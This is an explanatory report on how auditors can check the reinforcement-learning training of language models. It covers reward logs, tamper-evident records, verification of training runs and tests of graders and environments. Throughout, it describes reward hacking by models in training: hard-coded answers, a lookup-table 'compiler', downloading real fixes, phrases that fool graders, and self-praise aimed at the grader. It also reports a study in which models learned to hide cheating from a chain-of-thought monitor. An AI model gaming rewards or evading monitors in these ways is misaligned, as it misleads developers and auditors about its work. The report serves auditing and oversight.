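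There is little sign that leading developers adopted the proposal. It began in a policy white paper, which Lambert summarised in Interconnects' *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems*. A later Reward Reports workshop was meant to produce a set of examples and a list of refinements, and the Reward Reports website still mentions open questions about where the framework applies. Similar ideas keep appearing, though. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) proposes an "evidence card" that lists every component of the reward with its scale and timing, and includes at least one test of what happens when the important weights change.

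### The records behind a language model

A Reward Report is the developer's own description of its system. An auditor who wants to check that description needs the material underneath it.

| Record | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Reward code and grader prompts, in every version | What earned points at each stage of the run |
| Training environments, in every version | What the model could see, do and exploit |
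| Episode logs: text, tool results, total reward and its components | What the model did and what it got for it |
| Sampling mix | How often the model met each task, and which attempts never counted |
| Checkpoints | When a habit appeared, and whether later training removed it |
| Changes during the run, with reasons and approvals | Who changed the reward, and what they knew at the time |
| Known hacks and their fixes | What to search for, and whether a fix worked |
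| Models whose outputs became training material | Whether a habit could have come from another model |

If a grader is an ordinary program, the developer can keep each version of the code. For a language-model grader, the developer needs to keep the prompt, the rubric, the settings and the exact version of the model, since a supplier may update a model without changing its name. *Reward Engine* (2026) describes a suitable format for these records. Each version of a reward has its own identifier, a link to the version it came from, a list of the criteria that changed, and its reviews. Each review applies to one exact version, so an auditor can see if engineers approved one rubric but trained on another.

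The developer also needs a record of the run as a whole. Verma attaches a manifest to every checkpoint, a file that lists the versions of the model and software, the training algorithm, the random seeds, the filter applied to the data, and the program that computed the test scores. Most of these fields are there because something once went wrong. In one of Verma's experiments, the label named a 4-bit number format that the hardware couldn't run natively, and the run had used a different format. The checklist in *FSPO* (2026) has another useful item, a flag for uncommitted code changes. If an engineer edits the reward on the training machine and never commits the edit to the shared code, the official version of the reward isn't the one that trained the model.

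Developers could easily overlook the sampling mix. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026) describes runs in which the training software replaced every group whose 16 attempts had all earned the same reward, and computed the logged reward only afterwards. Each run's average logged reward stayed between 0.50 and 0.54 over 40 steps and could not show what the model had learned.

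The groups of attempts discarded from training may be the most important records for an audit of reward hacking, because they include any group in which every attempt earned full marks by hard-coding the answers. A developer that saves only the groups it trained on would lose the clearest evidence that a hack had become widespread.

The list of changes matters because a model keeps habits it learned from earlier rewards. Verma trained a search agent on a simple sum of several rewards. The agent got better at citing what it found and at keeping costs down, but its share of exactly correct answers fell. To correct this, Verma gave the side rewards only when the answer was right. If a developer made that change halfway through a run, an auditor who saw only the final formula would think the model had learned under a sensible reward from the start.

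In distillation, a developer trains a student model to match a teacher model's output, and Verma warns that the student may also copy the teacher's bad habits. An auditor who finds hard-coding in a student model whose own rewards look sound would want to examine the teacher's training records next.

### One episode, worked through

Suppose a developer trains a model on the list-searching task from earlier, where three tests all use the same long list. Version 7 of its reward is

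$$R = T + 0.3\,Q - 0.1\,E$$

where $T$ is 1 if the code passes every test and 0 otherwise, $Q$ is a score for code quality between 0 and 1 from a language-model grader, and $E$ is the number of badly formed commands. One attempt leaves the entry below. The fields come from Verma's list of what to log, and the values are made up.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| run_id, step, sample_id | run 12, step 140, attempt 3 of 4 |
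| prompt_hash | 9f3c… |
| completion_text | Code that returns "true" if the short list is [4, 3], otherwise "false" |
| tool_calls | 5, one of them badly formed |
| tool_responses_digest | 3 of 3 tests passed |
| reward_components | T = 1, Q = 0.8, E = 1 |
| reward_total | 1.14 |
| correct | No (fails on new lists) |
| parse_error, truncated | No, no |
| reward_version, parser_version | 7, 2 |

The auditor first recomputes the total as 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.14, which matches the recorded value. This only checks the arithmetic, so the auditor should also run the stored code against the tests again and resubmit it to the language model that graded it. The test results should be the same, but the auditor has to allow some tolerance in the grade because the model may not return exactly 0.8 again.

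To tell whether the attempt made hard-coding more or less likely, the auditor needs the totals for the other three attempts in the group as well as this one. If the others earned 1.18, 0.06 and 0.02, the group average is 0.60. This attempt is 0.54 above that average, so the training step made hard-coding more likely.

Suppose the engineers notice the problem at step 200 and introduce version 8, which subtracts one point for hard-coded answers. Under version 8, this attempt would have earned 0.14. If it was the only hard-coded attempt in its group, it would have been 0.21 below the group's new average of 0.35. Without the reward_version field, an auditor who recomputed the reward with the current code would take the stored 1.14 for a mistake or a forgery.

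It would be worse if the developer had rescored its old logs and overwritten the original scores. The entry would then show 0.14, and the auditor would conclude that training discouraged hard-coding at step 140, when it had encouraged it. Rescoring is useful, and Verma recommends keeping logs partly for that purpose, but the new scores should go in a separate field next to the ones used in training.

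Each missing field would hide something different from an auditor. Without the code, the entry looks like an ordinary success. Without the components, the total of 1.14 could also come from a clean attempt with a quality score of about 0.47 and no badly formed commands. If the developer never ran the stricter check behind the "correct" field, an auditor would see no sign of a problem in the numbers.

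An auditor would also need the parser version. In the framework Verma used, the reward function often receives only the finished text and the reference answer, so a separate parser has to extract the tool calls from the text. Changing the parser can change the reward components even if the model's behaviour stays the same.

Some of Verma's fields save space by storing only a digest (a short stand-in for a longer text). That is enough for a developer who has the original elsewhere, but an outside auditor needs the original too, because a prompt can't be recovered from its digest. Zarov and colleagues kept the full text of every tool result, every error, and the reason each session ended. They also confirmed each finding from their own audits against the raw event logs before acting on it.

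### Altered, missing and false records

An auditor who receives all of these records still has to ask whether the developer changed any, left some out, or logged false information.

Hashes help with the first problem. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. If anyone changes a single character, the fingerprint comes out completely different. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, links the records of small training runs into a chain:

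$$h_t = H\left(h_{t-1}\,\Vert\,\text{record}_t\right)$$

The hash function $H$ computes each fingerprint from the previous fingerprint joined to the new record. The log is append-only, meaning the software adds entries at the end and never revises old ones. If someone edits record 500, every fingerprint from that point on changes. A developer in full control of the log could recompute them all, so someone else must hold the latest fingerprint before the edit. Sending one to an outside party every day would take almost no effort and wouldn't disclose the log's contents.

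An auditor can also use Liu's chain to detect some omissions. Each entry records the model's hash before and after one adjustment, so if the developer leaves out an adjustment, the "after" hash of one entry won't match the "before" hash of the next. To check for missing episodes, the auditor can start by counting them. A run of 200 rounds, with 64 groups per round and 16 attempts per group, should have 204,800 episodes in its log, including the ones the software discarded.

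None of this guarantees that a record is accurate. If the logging software writes down the wrong reward, the chain preserves that error. Liu says explicitly that an intact chain doesn't establish that the record was written honestly, or that it came from the training run it supposedly describes.

To test whether records are true, an auditor has to repeat some of the training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) calls the settings, data and checkpoints of a run its training transcript, and notes that repeating a whole run would take as much computing power as the original. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) developed a method that takes less computing power, which they call proof of training data.

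1. Before training, the developer commits to a random seed that fixes the starting model and the order of the data. This makes it much harder to construct a false history afterwards that ends in the same model.
2. The developer saves checkpoints during training, as it normally would.
3. The auditor chooses a few stretches between checkpoints, repeats the training on the declared data, and compares the results with the saved checkpoints.
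4. For the other stretches, the auditor uses a quicker test. A model does unusually well for a while on data it has just learned from, so the declared data should show a jump at the right checkpoint.

In step 3, a stretch passes if

$$\frac{\lVert \hat W_i - W_i\rVert}{\tfrac12\left(\lVert \hat W_i - W_{i-1}\rVert+\lVert W_i - W_{i-1}\rVert\right)} < \varepsilon$$

$W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are the saved checkpoints at the start and end of the stretch, and $\hat W_i$ is the auditor's own result. The fraction compares the difference between $\hat W_i$ and $W_i$ with how far training moved the model.

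Choi and colleagues estimate that the method's extra computation can be as little as 1.3% of that used in the original run. They tested the method on small language models and caught a wide variety of attacks, but they describe it as a set of heuristics, not a proof. It would also almost certainly miss a change to only a few data points.

The test needs a tolerance, $\varepsilon$, because computers round numbers. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. It computes 1,000 + 4 as 1,000, so adding 4 twice still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors split long sums in different ways, so even a correct repetition may not match the original exactly, as *Hawkeye* (2026) notes. A dishonest developer might be able to hide a small change inside the tolerance.

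Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed the tolerance in *OPEN-1B*. Their software fixes the order of every sum, so that any step of a large run can be repeated on an ordinary computer with exactly the same bits. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters this way and released the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Repeating the whole run is too expensive for any single auditor, so they want many people to check one step each. They worry that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, and that looser methods would miss it. Their method is somewhat slower, and *OVIG* (2026) describes exact repetition as difficult to deploy in training systems that developers have tuned for performance.

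*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes a compromise. Its software takes a compact fingerprint of the model at every update, adds it to a signed chain, and reruns randomly selected updates while training continues. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the software made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times the memory. Outsiders can check the resulting certificate without learning the training method. In the practical version, however, the program that signs the chain runs on the developer's machines, and the guarantee assumes that the developer can't forge or alter that program.

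The number of repetitions needed depends on what share of the records the developer falsified. The arithmetic is the same as for sampling episodes, so about 300 reliable checks are enough if 1% of the records are false, and about 30,000 if one in 10,000 is. *IMMACULATE* (2026), which is about checking a company that serves a model to customers, points out that the number of checks needed doesn't depend on the total volume. This helps auditors of very large runs, but a single false record will usually go undetected.

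These methods mostly deal with training on fixed data. For reinforcement learning, an auditor would have to check that the logged episodes and rewards lead to the next checkpoint, and that the current checkpoint could have produced those episodes. Existing methods could probably handle the first check. An auditor could then catch a developer that logged version 8 rewards while training on version 7, if the difference was larger than the tolerance. The second check is harder because it requires repeating the episodes, and a coding agent may have used websites or software that have since changed. Liu could repeat episodes exactly because the tasks were small simulations, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with recorded starting conditions.

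An auditor who doubts that the records are complete can also look for traces of training in the model. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares a released model with an earlier checkpoint to test whether particular prompts were used in its reinforcement learning. Prompts that the model could already handle leave little trace, since it learned little from them. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites findings that such tests can't reliably confirm or refute that a specific record was used. If a test is positive for a task missing from the records, the auditor has good reason to ask the developer about it, but the result doesn't prove that the developer left anything out.

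### Storage, privacy and secrecy

Verma suggests logging all test episodes but only a sample of training episodes if the logs get too large. That is reasonable for someone who, like Verma, works with one or a few graphics processors, but less convincing for a large developer. Ten million episodes of 50,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word) come to about 2 terabytes of text, at roughly 4 bytes per token. A single checkpoint of a model with a trillion parameters takes up the same space at 2 bytes per parameter. Screenshots and copies of the environments would add to the total, but the text of the episodes takes up little space compared with the checkpoints.

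Sampling can also miss rare events. If a hack occurred in 200 of those ten million episodes, a random 1% sample would contain two cases on average, with a 13% chance of containing none. If a developer has to store less, keeping fewer checkpoints loses less information than sampling episodes. With one checkpoint every 100 steps, an auditor can still recreate the model at any step by rerunning at most 99 steps, as long as the developer kept the data and the full state of the training software.

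Rewards based on real users' conversations raise more privacy problems than coding and mathematics environments, which seldom need personal data. Meta had BlenderBot 3's users agree to let it publish their chats and asked them not to mention names, addresses or phone numbers, so privacy depended heavily on the users' care. Deleting data protects privacy but can also remove evidence an auditor needs. Gilbert and colleagues describe MovieLens, a film recommender that started with about 2.8 million ratings from an older site. The owner withdrew that dataset in 2004, and privacy concerns keep it unavailable, so nobody can now reconstruct how the first version learned. A developer can reduce this conflict between privacy and auditing by putting only a conversation's hash in the chain and storing the text separately. It can then delete the text on request without breaking the chain, and log the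 deletion and its reason.

Trade secrets are harder to accommodate. Rewards and environments are among the things developers least want competitors to see, and Choi and colleagues assume an auditor who can be trusted with the data and the model. Methods like that of Liu and Sharma let a developer prove that it followed a procedure without revealing it, but an auditor also has to judge whether the reward was good. Even if a certificate showed that the developer applied version 7 of the reward faithfully for the whole run, the auditor would still have to read that version to see that three tests on one list encourage hard-coding.

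Developers should keep records for as long as an auditor may need them. People may discover a fault years after release, and models trained on the original model's output can inherit its behavior. The reward code, manifests, changelogs and hashes are small enough to keep indefinitely. For episode logs and a selection of checkpoints, a sensible minimum is as long as the model or any model trained on its output is in use, plus time for an investigation, or longer if the law requires it. The developer should also set the deletion schedule before training starts and suspend it when an investigation opens, so that nobody can decide what to delete after seeing what the records contain.

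## How can an auditor check the rewards and the training tasks?

An auditor also has to test the graders and the tasks, because even complete and accurate records of what a developer rewarded don't show whether the rewards went to the right behaviour. A grader can reward hacks, and it can also fail to credit good work, which trains the model to avoid a sound method.

### The Avalon-M1 audit

General Reasoning, the company that trained the agent-team model Avalon-M1, has published an unusually detailed account of such tests. Zarov and colleagues checked their 147 training environments before the run began, but they found many kinds of fault only once the model was trying to earn rewards in them. They therefore kept auditing during the run, starting a new round every one to three days. Each round covered 10,000 to 100,000 episodes and included four kinds of check.

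1. They looked for events that should never happen anywhere in the run, such as an episode with two final results or a reward that isn't a finite number.
2. They measured how many episodes each environment lost to crashes and other technical failures. If an environment reports a crash as a score of zero, training treats it as a real failure. For example, if long solutions crash more often, the model learns to avoid them.
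3. They searched the model's commands and the environment's replies for suspicious patterns, such as reading the grader's files, downloading code from a public site, or running a script over all the test cases.
4. They looked for large clusters of episodes with exactly the same score, which usually mean that a constant answer earns it. They also took the three best episodes in each environment, rebuilt the submitted work from the model's edits, and checked what it did.

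Inspecting the top three episodes from each of 147 environments is efficient because these 441 episodes are a tiny part of a round but are among those that training reinforces most.

Over the run, the team merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. Many of the fixes dealt with crashes and timeouts. The table lists the faults in rewards and grading, and an environment can appear in more than one row.

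| Fault | Example | Environments fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The environment reveals the answer | Feedback on a failed attempt lists every hidden test by name | 60 |
| Wrong grading or a broken task | The reference answer is wrong, or no solution can pass | 34 |
| A constant answer scores well | Printing "error" for every input earns most of the marks | 16 |
| The program passes the work to another tool | A server meant to be new Rust code simply starts a Python one | 15 |
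| The solution is still in reach | The project's version history contains the real fix | 14 |
| Badly designed reward | The reward rises with the number of tool calls | 11 |
| Failure of a language-model grader | The grader replies without a verdict | 11 |
| Lookup table | The program contains stored answers to the public tests | 2 |

Most leaks of the answer happened by accident, when an environment included the reference answer in its feedback, in the data attached to a tool's result, or in an error message meant to help the model try again. The repaired environments return only whether the attempt was correct, its score and some counts.

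Lookup tables were rare, but one produced the most extreme score. The task was to write a C compiler from scratch. The test programs were public, and the environment contained gcc, an existing C compiler, because a later step needed it. One agent ran gcc on the test programs, stored the results, and submitted a "compiler" that recognised each program and returned the stored result. The developers had expected something like this and graded on altered copies of the programs, with new variable names and different spacing. But the agent's table ignored names and spacing, so it matched all 518 altered programs. The submission scored 1,247, while the best genuine compiler scored 289.

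The developers then made deeper changes to the programs, such as adding redundant brackets and writing constants in another form, and the table missed 98.6% of the altered programs. An altered test is useful only if it changes whatever a cheating program might rely on. Nobody can list all of those features in advance, so Zarov and colleagues regard generating new programs for every build as the complete fix.

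### Why closing one route often moves the hack

Several coding environments gave the model a project's full version history, including the real fix for the bug it had to repair. The team removed the later history, but a later audit of one of these environments found that the model had downloaded the project or its fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 episodes. The average reward was 0.58 in those episodes and 0.05 in the rest.

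Removing the history blocks one way of getting the answer, but having the answer still increases the reward, so training reinforces any attempt that gets it another way. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a similar effect in learned reward models, where correcting one bias shifts training pressure to another.

A developer's list of fixes is therefore weak evidence that the hacking stopped. An auditor should ask for episodes from after each fix and check whether the suspicious scores disappeared or the model now gets them another way. The more durable fixes in the Avalon-M1 run enforced the task's central requirement. For example, when a task requires writing a program from scratch, the environment checks the source code and how it builds, so developers don't have to anticipate every tool the program might call.

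Tighter checks can also reject legitimate work. The team had to repair 23 environments in which a check blocked legitimate programs or the model couldn't see its own results. An auditor who counts only the hacks that a fix prevented would miss these problems.

### Policies that should score nothing

In one environment, the model had to write a graphics driver. Some of the visible tests checked whether the driver could compile a small graphics program, and in 93% of these the expected result was failure. A driver that always reported failure passed all of that 93%. The three top scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.76, and this trick accounted for about 80% of each, or roughly 0.6. The best driver that didn't use the trick scored 0.37 in total.

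The remedy is chance-corrected credit, which pays only for doing better than an answer that ignores the question. One version is Youden's J:

$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

Sensitivity is the share of valid programs that the driver accepts, and specificity is the share of invalid programs that it rejects. Suppose 7 of 100 programs are valid. The honest driver in this example is made up.

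| Driver | Valid programs accepted | Invalid programs rejected | Accuracy | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports failure | 0 of 7 | 93 of 93 | 93% | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Honest but imperfect | 5 of 7 | 80 of 93 | 85% | 0.71 + 0.86 − 1 = 0.57 |

Training on plain accuracy would push the model from the honest driver towards the useless one, whereas Youden's J scores the honest driver higher. A driver that accepts programs at random also scores zero on average under Youden's J, because if it accepts a share $q$ of all programs whatever they contain, its sensitivity is $q$, its specificity is $1-q$, and $J$ is zero.

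Other formulas that look fair can fail this test. One cryptography environment multiplied the pass rate on valid cases by the pass rate on invalid ones. Under that rule, a constant answer scores zero, but a coin flip scores a quarter of the marks, since ½ × ½ = ¼. In a simulation by Zarov and colleagues, a coin-flipper would have scored about 12,200, eight times the score of their own partial solution. Youden's J can also be unreliable when there are few cases. With only seven valid programs, luck can easily move a coin-flipper's score by 0.2 in either direction, so the tests need enough valid and invalid cases.

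An auditor can look for such faults by testing how the grader scores trivial policies, such as giving an empty, constant or random answer, or taking no action. Zhu, Jin and colleagues did this with τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). Some of τ-bench's airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and the right outcome is that nothing happens. An agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent running on GPT-4o. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that an agent could pass 5 of the 115 retail tasks by doing nothing. That check cost almost nothing because it didn't call a model.

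A language-model grader can also mark trivial answers as correct. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed and the model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model was writing only openings such as "Thought process:", and the grader marked them as correct even though it had been given the correct answers. On one set of general reasoning questions, the grader accepted that phrase alone in 67% of cases, compared with 29% for GPT-4o and 0.5% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Zhao and colleagues trained a new grader with 20,000 extra examples of empty openings marked as wrong, and false approvals fell almost to zero.

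### Attacks on the tests

Trivial policies catch only crude faults. To look for subtler ones, an auditor can have a capable model try to pass a task's tests without doing the task. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, tried this on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of real software bugs. The model wrote patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug, and Rajan compared each patch's behaviour with that of the project's real fix on 6 to 12 inputs. A task counted as hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the real fix.

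With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of the tasks were hackable. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, an average of 57.8% were hackable over three runs. The tests were the same each time, so a hackability rate means little unless the auditor names the attacker. Both attackers saw the start of the real fix, which a model in training normally wouldn't. Without that excerpt, Sonnet 5.5 could hack 32% of the tasks. A patch that behaves differently from the real fix isn't always wrong. If a task counts only when the difference shows up on an input that the bug report describes, the rates with the excerpt fall to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

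Running the patches guards against false alarms. When Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see the real fix, 31% of its passing "exploits" were in fact the real fix, which the model had rediscovered or perhaps remembered. An auditor who counted every passing patch as a hack would have wrongly flagged sound tests as exploitable.

Rajan also examined patches that had already been used to train a coding model. The public dataset SWE-smith includes about 5,000 such patches, each of which other researchers had kept because it passed its tests. Of the 873 that Rajan compared with the real fix, 19.4% behaved differently on an input from the bug report, and a language-model reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong. One of the wrong patches detected the random numbers in the test and returned answers from a table. A second language-model reviewer was stricter, and no person checked either reviewer's verdicts. But Rajan found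 the differences in behaviour by running the code, so they don't depend on a reviewer's judgement.

For tasks whose output is data, Rajan damaged correct outputs in known ways and checked whether the grader detected the damage. Of 40 scientific tasks, 5 had graders that accepted clearly wrong results. One grader checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full marks even when the rest of the answer was missing. Models used to attack the graders had found none of these faults.

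Repairs to the tasks need the same scrutiny. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the exploits, and 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result rejected the real fix. A language-model judge reported that 7 of 8 hackable tasks were now sound, but Rajan ran the tests and found that only one was.

Developers use similar methods on a larger scale. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Xiaomi prepared its coding tasks. Xiaomi ran the tests for each real fix eight times to catch tests that pass or fail at random. A coding agent attempted every task four times, and an auditing agent judged the attempts independently and compared its verdicts with the rewards. This catches wrongly rewarded attempts and good solutions that the tests reject. A "hack agent" then searched the environments for exploits. Each round of repairs exposed more weaknesses, and Xiaomi continued until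 the agent found none.

### Graders that need judgement

For tasks without a definite right answer, the natural check is to have people grade a sample of answers and compare their verdicts with the training grader's. The choice of sample matters a great deal. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, with a language model checking each answer against a rubric. They compared this grader with a panel of three stronger models, used as a stand-in for people. The panel's members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other.

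On answers from the untrained model, a cheap grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria. That might look acceptable. The researchers then followed what happened to new credit during training, using this measure:

$$E(t)=\frac{\sum w\,N_t\,X_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

The sums run over every rubric criterion for every test question, and $w$ is a criterion's weight. $N_t$ is 1 if the training grader gives credit for the criterion at checkpoint $t$ but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. $X_t$ is 1 if all three panel members reject the credit. $E(t)$ is the share of newly earned credit that the panel considers wrong.

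With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. An auditor should therefore compare the grader's judgments with human judgments on answers from late checkpoints, where agreement may be far worse than at the start of training. The grader's most common mistake was to give full credit when a criterion required two things and the answer contained only one.

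A better grader kept the share between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Even with this grader, judges who followed the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges who didn't use it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the rubric rewarded completeness most. An auditor therefore has to read the rubric as well as measure how faithfully the grader applies it. The auditor should also note whether the grader sees the model's chain of thought, because showing it to the grader creates a separate problem.

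A model can exploit a grader by addressing it directly. *AdvancedIF* (2025) reports that a model in training began to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the grader. The model's developers added a criterion against such self-praise to every task, and the behaviour stopped.

### Biases in a learned reward model

A reward model trained on human preferences has no rubric or tests to read, so an auditor has to infer what it rewards from its scores. The standard method is to write pairs of answers that differ in one respect and see which one scores higher. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available reward models this way, including the top-ranked model on a standard leaderboard.

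One test for length bias compared a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem with a short correct answer and with a long correct one. A fair reward model would prefer the correct answer equally often at either length. An older model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, penalised length so much that a short wrong answer could beat a long correct one. When the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

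They also tested whether the models reward flattery. They took questions that a reward model had answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models went along with it in 24% to 63% of cases. The wording of a single pair of answers can skew the result, so *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and compared the averages.

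Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length, uncertainty and the order of answers by removing one direction from the reward model's internal activity. The same method failed for flattery because it also made the models less willing to agree with users who were right. A developer that says it has corrected its reward model should therefore report results for other biases too, from before and after the change.

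### Watching for what shouldn't change

The methods described so far require the auditor to guess what might be wrong. Monitoring during training can reveal faults nobody guessed, if the developer tracks quantities that the reward shouldn't affect. The basic warning sign is again a gap between the reward and an independent measure. Verma mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps as accuracy declined. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the score on a separate health benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although the training reward didn't reflect the decline.

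Independent grading is expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to detect reward hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. This probability tracked the panel's scores closely and levelled off or fell when real progress stopped. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a stress test that changes the formatting of the model's answers and, separately, damages their meaning. If changing the formatting moves the score more than damaging the meaning does, the recent gains are suspect. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests how well such detectors work by planting known biases in a grader and checking whether the resulting hacks are visible in the training attempts.

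OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins and gremlins increasingly often. Users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI then compared training outputs for the same task that did and did not contain the words. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores on average to outputs containing the words. The company had applied that reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of goblins also became more common without those instructions.

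OpenAI could have run this simple comparison earlier if anyone had thought to count mentions of goblins. It first measured the increase after releasing GPT-5.1, and by the time it found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training. An auditor could automate the search by comparing how often each common word and format appears at successive checkpoints, then testing whether the reward favours those whose frequency rose most.

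### What an outsider could repeat

General Reasoning audited itself. It decided what to look for and what to publish, and no outsider confirmed the 305 fixes. An auditor of the finished model would also want to know how much of the model's reward came from hacks before the repairs, which the count of repaired environments doesn't measure.

Independent checks can find flaws in the environments a developer releases. When General Reasoning used coding environments that Xiaomi had released from its MiMo project, it found that 519 of 2,698 tasks, about a fifth, still had the finished solution on the main branch of the task's repository. The public copies may differ from those that Xiaomi's hack agent had cleared. Still, a developer's statement that its own search found no more exploits doesn't show that the environments others receive are free of them.

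Outsiders can easily test open environments and open reward models. Rajan's checks of SWE-bench Verified and two public training sets cost about $87 in model fees, and the SWE-smith part cost about five cents per attempt. Long tasks would cost more, but a university group could afford to test a sample of a few hundred. Repairs are much more expensive. The maintainers of another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, and Rajan's attacker could still hack 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version. Continuous monitoring costs even more. In Xiaomi's larger run, grading of all kinds took 12.7% of a $2.6 million training budget, or about $330,000.

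The company built most of the Avalon-M1 environments in-house and plans to release them, but outsiders can't test them until it does. An auditor would need the developer's cooperation to test private environments, and some checks would also require access to the training episodes.

Auditors could use Zhu and colleagues' checklist as a starting point for setting pass marks. It covers points such as whether the environment prevents the agent from accessing the answers, and whether there is evidence that a language-model grader agrees with people. An audit would also need numerical limits, agreed before testing starts. The table gives some plausible ones.

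| Test | What the auditor needs | Possible pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Empty, constant and random answers | Tasks and grader | Scores close to zero |
| Repeated grading of the reference solution | Tasks, grader and reference solutions | A pass every time |
| Attack by a named model | Tasks, grader and reference solutions | Exploits in no more than an agreed share of a random sample |
| Comparison with human graders | Answers from late checkpoints | Agreement about as high as between two people |
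| Pairs of answers that differ in one respect | The ability to score text with the reward model | An irrelevant difference rarely changes the order |
| Review of rewarded episodes | Training episodes | Fewer wrongly rewarded episodes than the developer claims |

The model used for the attack should be at least as capable as the one in training. A weaker model would miss flaws in the environments that the model in training can exploit, especially since the model in training makes many thousands of attempts.

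These methods give an idea of how demanding it is to claim, as in the earlier example, that hacking accounts for less than 1% of passing episodes. SWE-smith's 6.9% would far exceed that limit. In a newer public set from the chip company Nvidia, Rajan judged 9 of 384 rewarded attempts (2.3%) to be wrong, and even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, 1.2%, was above the limit. But seven of the nine were incomplete fixes or fixes that broke something else, which may have been honest mistakes. Whether they count as hacking depends on the claim's written definition.

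## How can an auditor detect a reward that reached the model's reasoning?

A grader that can read the model's chain of thought may reward or punish what the model writes there. The model can then raise its score by changing its written reasoning without changing its behaviour. Leading developers say they try to prevent this, but Anthropic and OpenAI have each found that it happened by accident in several of their models. An auditor can detect the fault by testing the graders, which takes fairly little work, but finding out whether the fault changed the model is much harder.

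### Why developers keep graders away from the reasoning

A model's reasoning often reveals misconduct that its actions don't. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's most advanced model at the time discovered two tricks during training that worked in nearly all of its coding environments. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an exception that made the software skip them. GPT-4o, an older and weaker model used as a monitor, caught 60% of these hacks when it saw only the model's actions and outputs, and 95% when it also saw the reasoning.

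The obvious next step is to punish the model whenever its reasoning reveals a plan to cheat. Baker and colleagues tried this on a less advanced model. They gave it coding tasks and told it not to edit the tests, but left it able to do so. They counted an attempt as cheating if it passed all the tests but failed at least one after they undid the model's changes. When rewarded only for passing, the model learned to cheat and wrote openly about it. By halfway through training, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught almost every case.

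The researchers then trained the model again, rewarding it only when it passed the tests without setting off the monitor. At first, the model solved more tasks honestly and cheated no more than before. Later it learned to cheat without mentioning it. It still cheated less than the first model, but at a substantial rate, and the monitor now caught almost none of the cheating. In one example, the model described several sensible ways to fix the code, but then changed a test to make it pass instead.

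Without their independent measure of cheating, Baker and colleagues would have seen only that the monitor had stopped flagging it. They therefore recommend against putting strong training pressure on the reasoning, even if the model performs somewhat worse as a result.

The experiment applied a deliberate penalty throughout training, and the cheating was simple enough that the model could do it without writing out a plan. In the later accidents, graders saw the reasoning in a small share of episodes, and nobody intended them to judge it. The experiment therefore gives auditors a reason to investigate accidental exposures, but they can't use it to determine how much damage one did.

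### The accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI

The first case at Anthropic was found because an outside reviewer asked about it. METR was reviewing the company's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its work, and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). One was that the model had received no direct penalty for reasoning about topics like deception or reward hacking. Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on the reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

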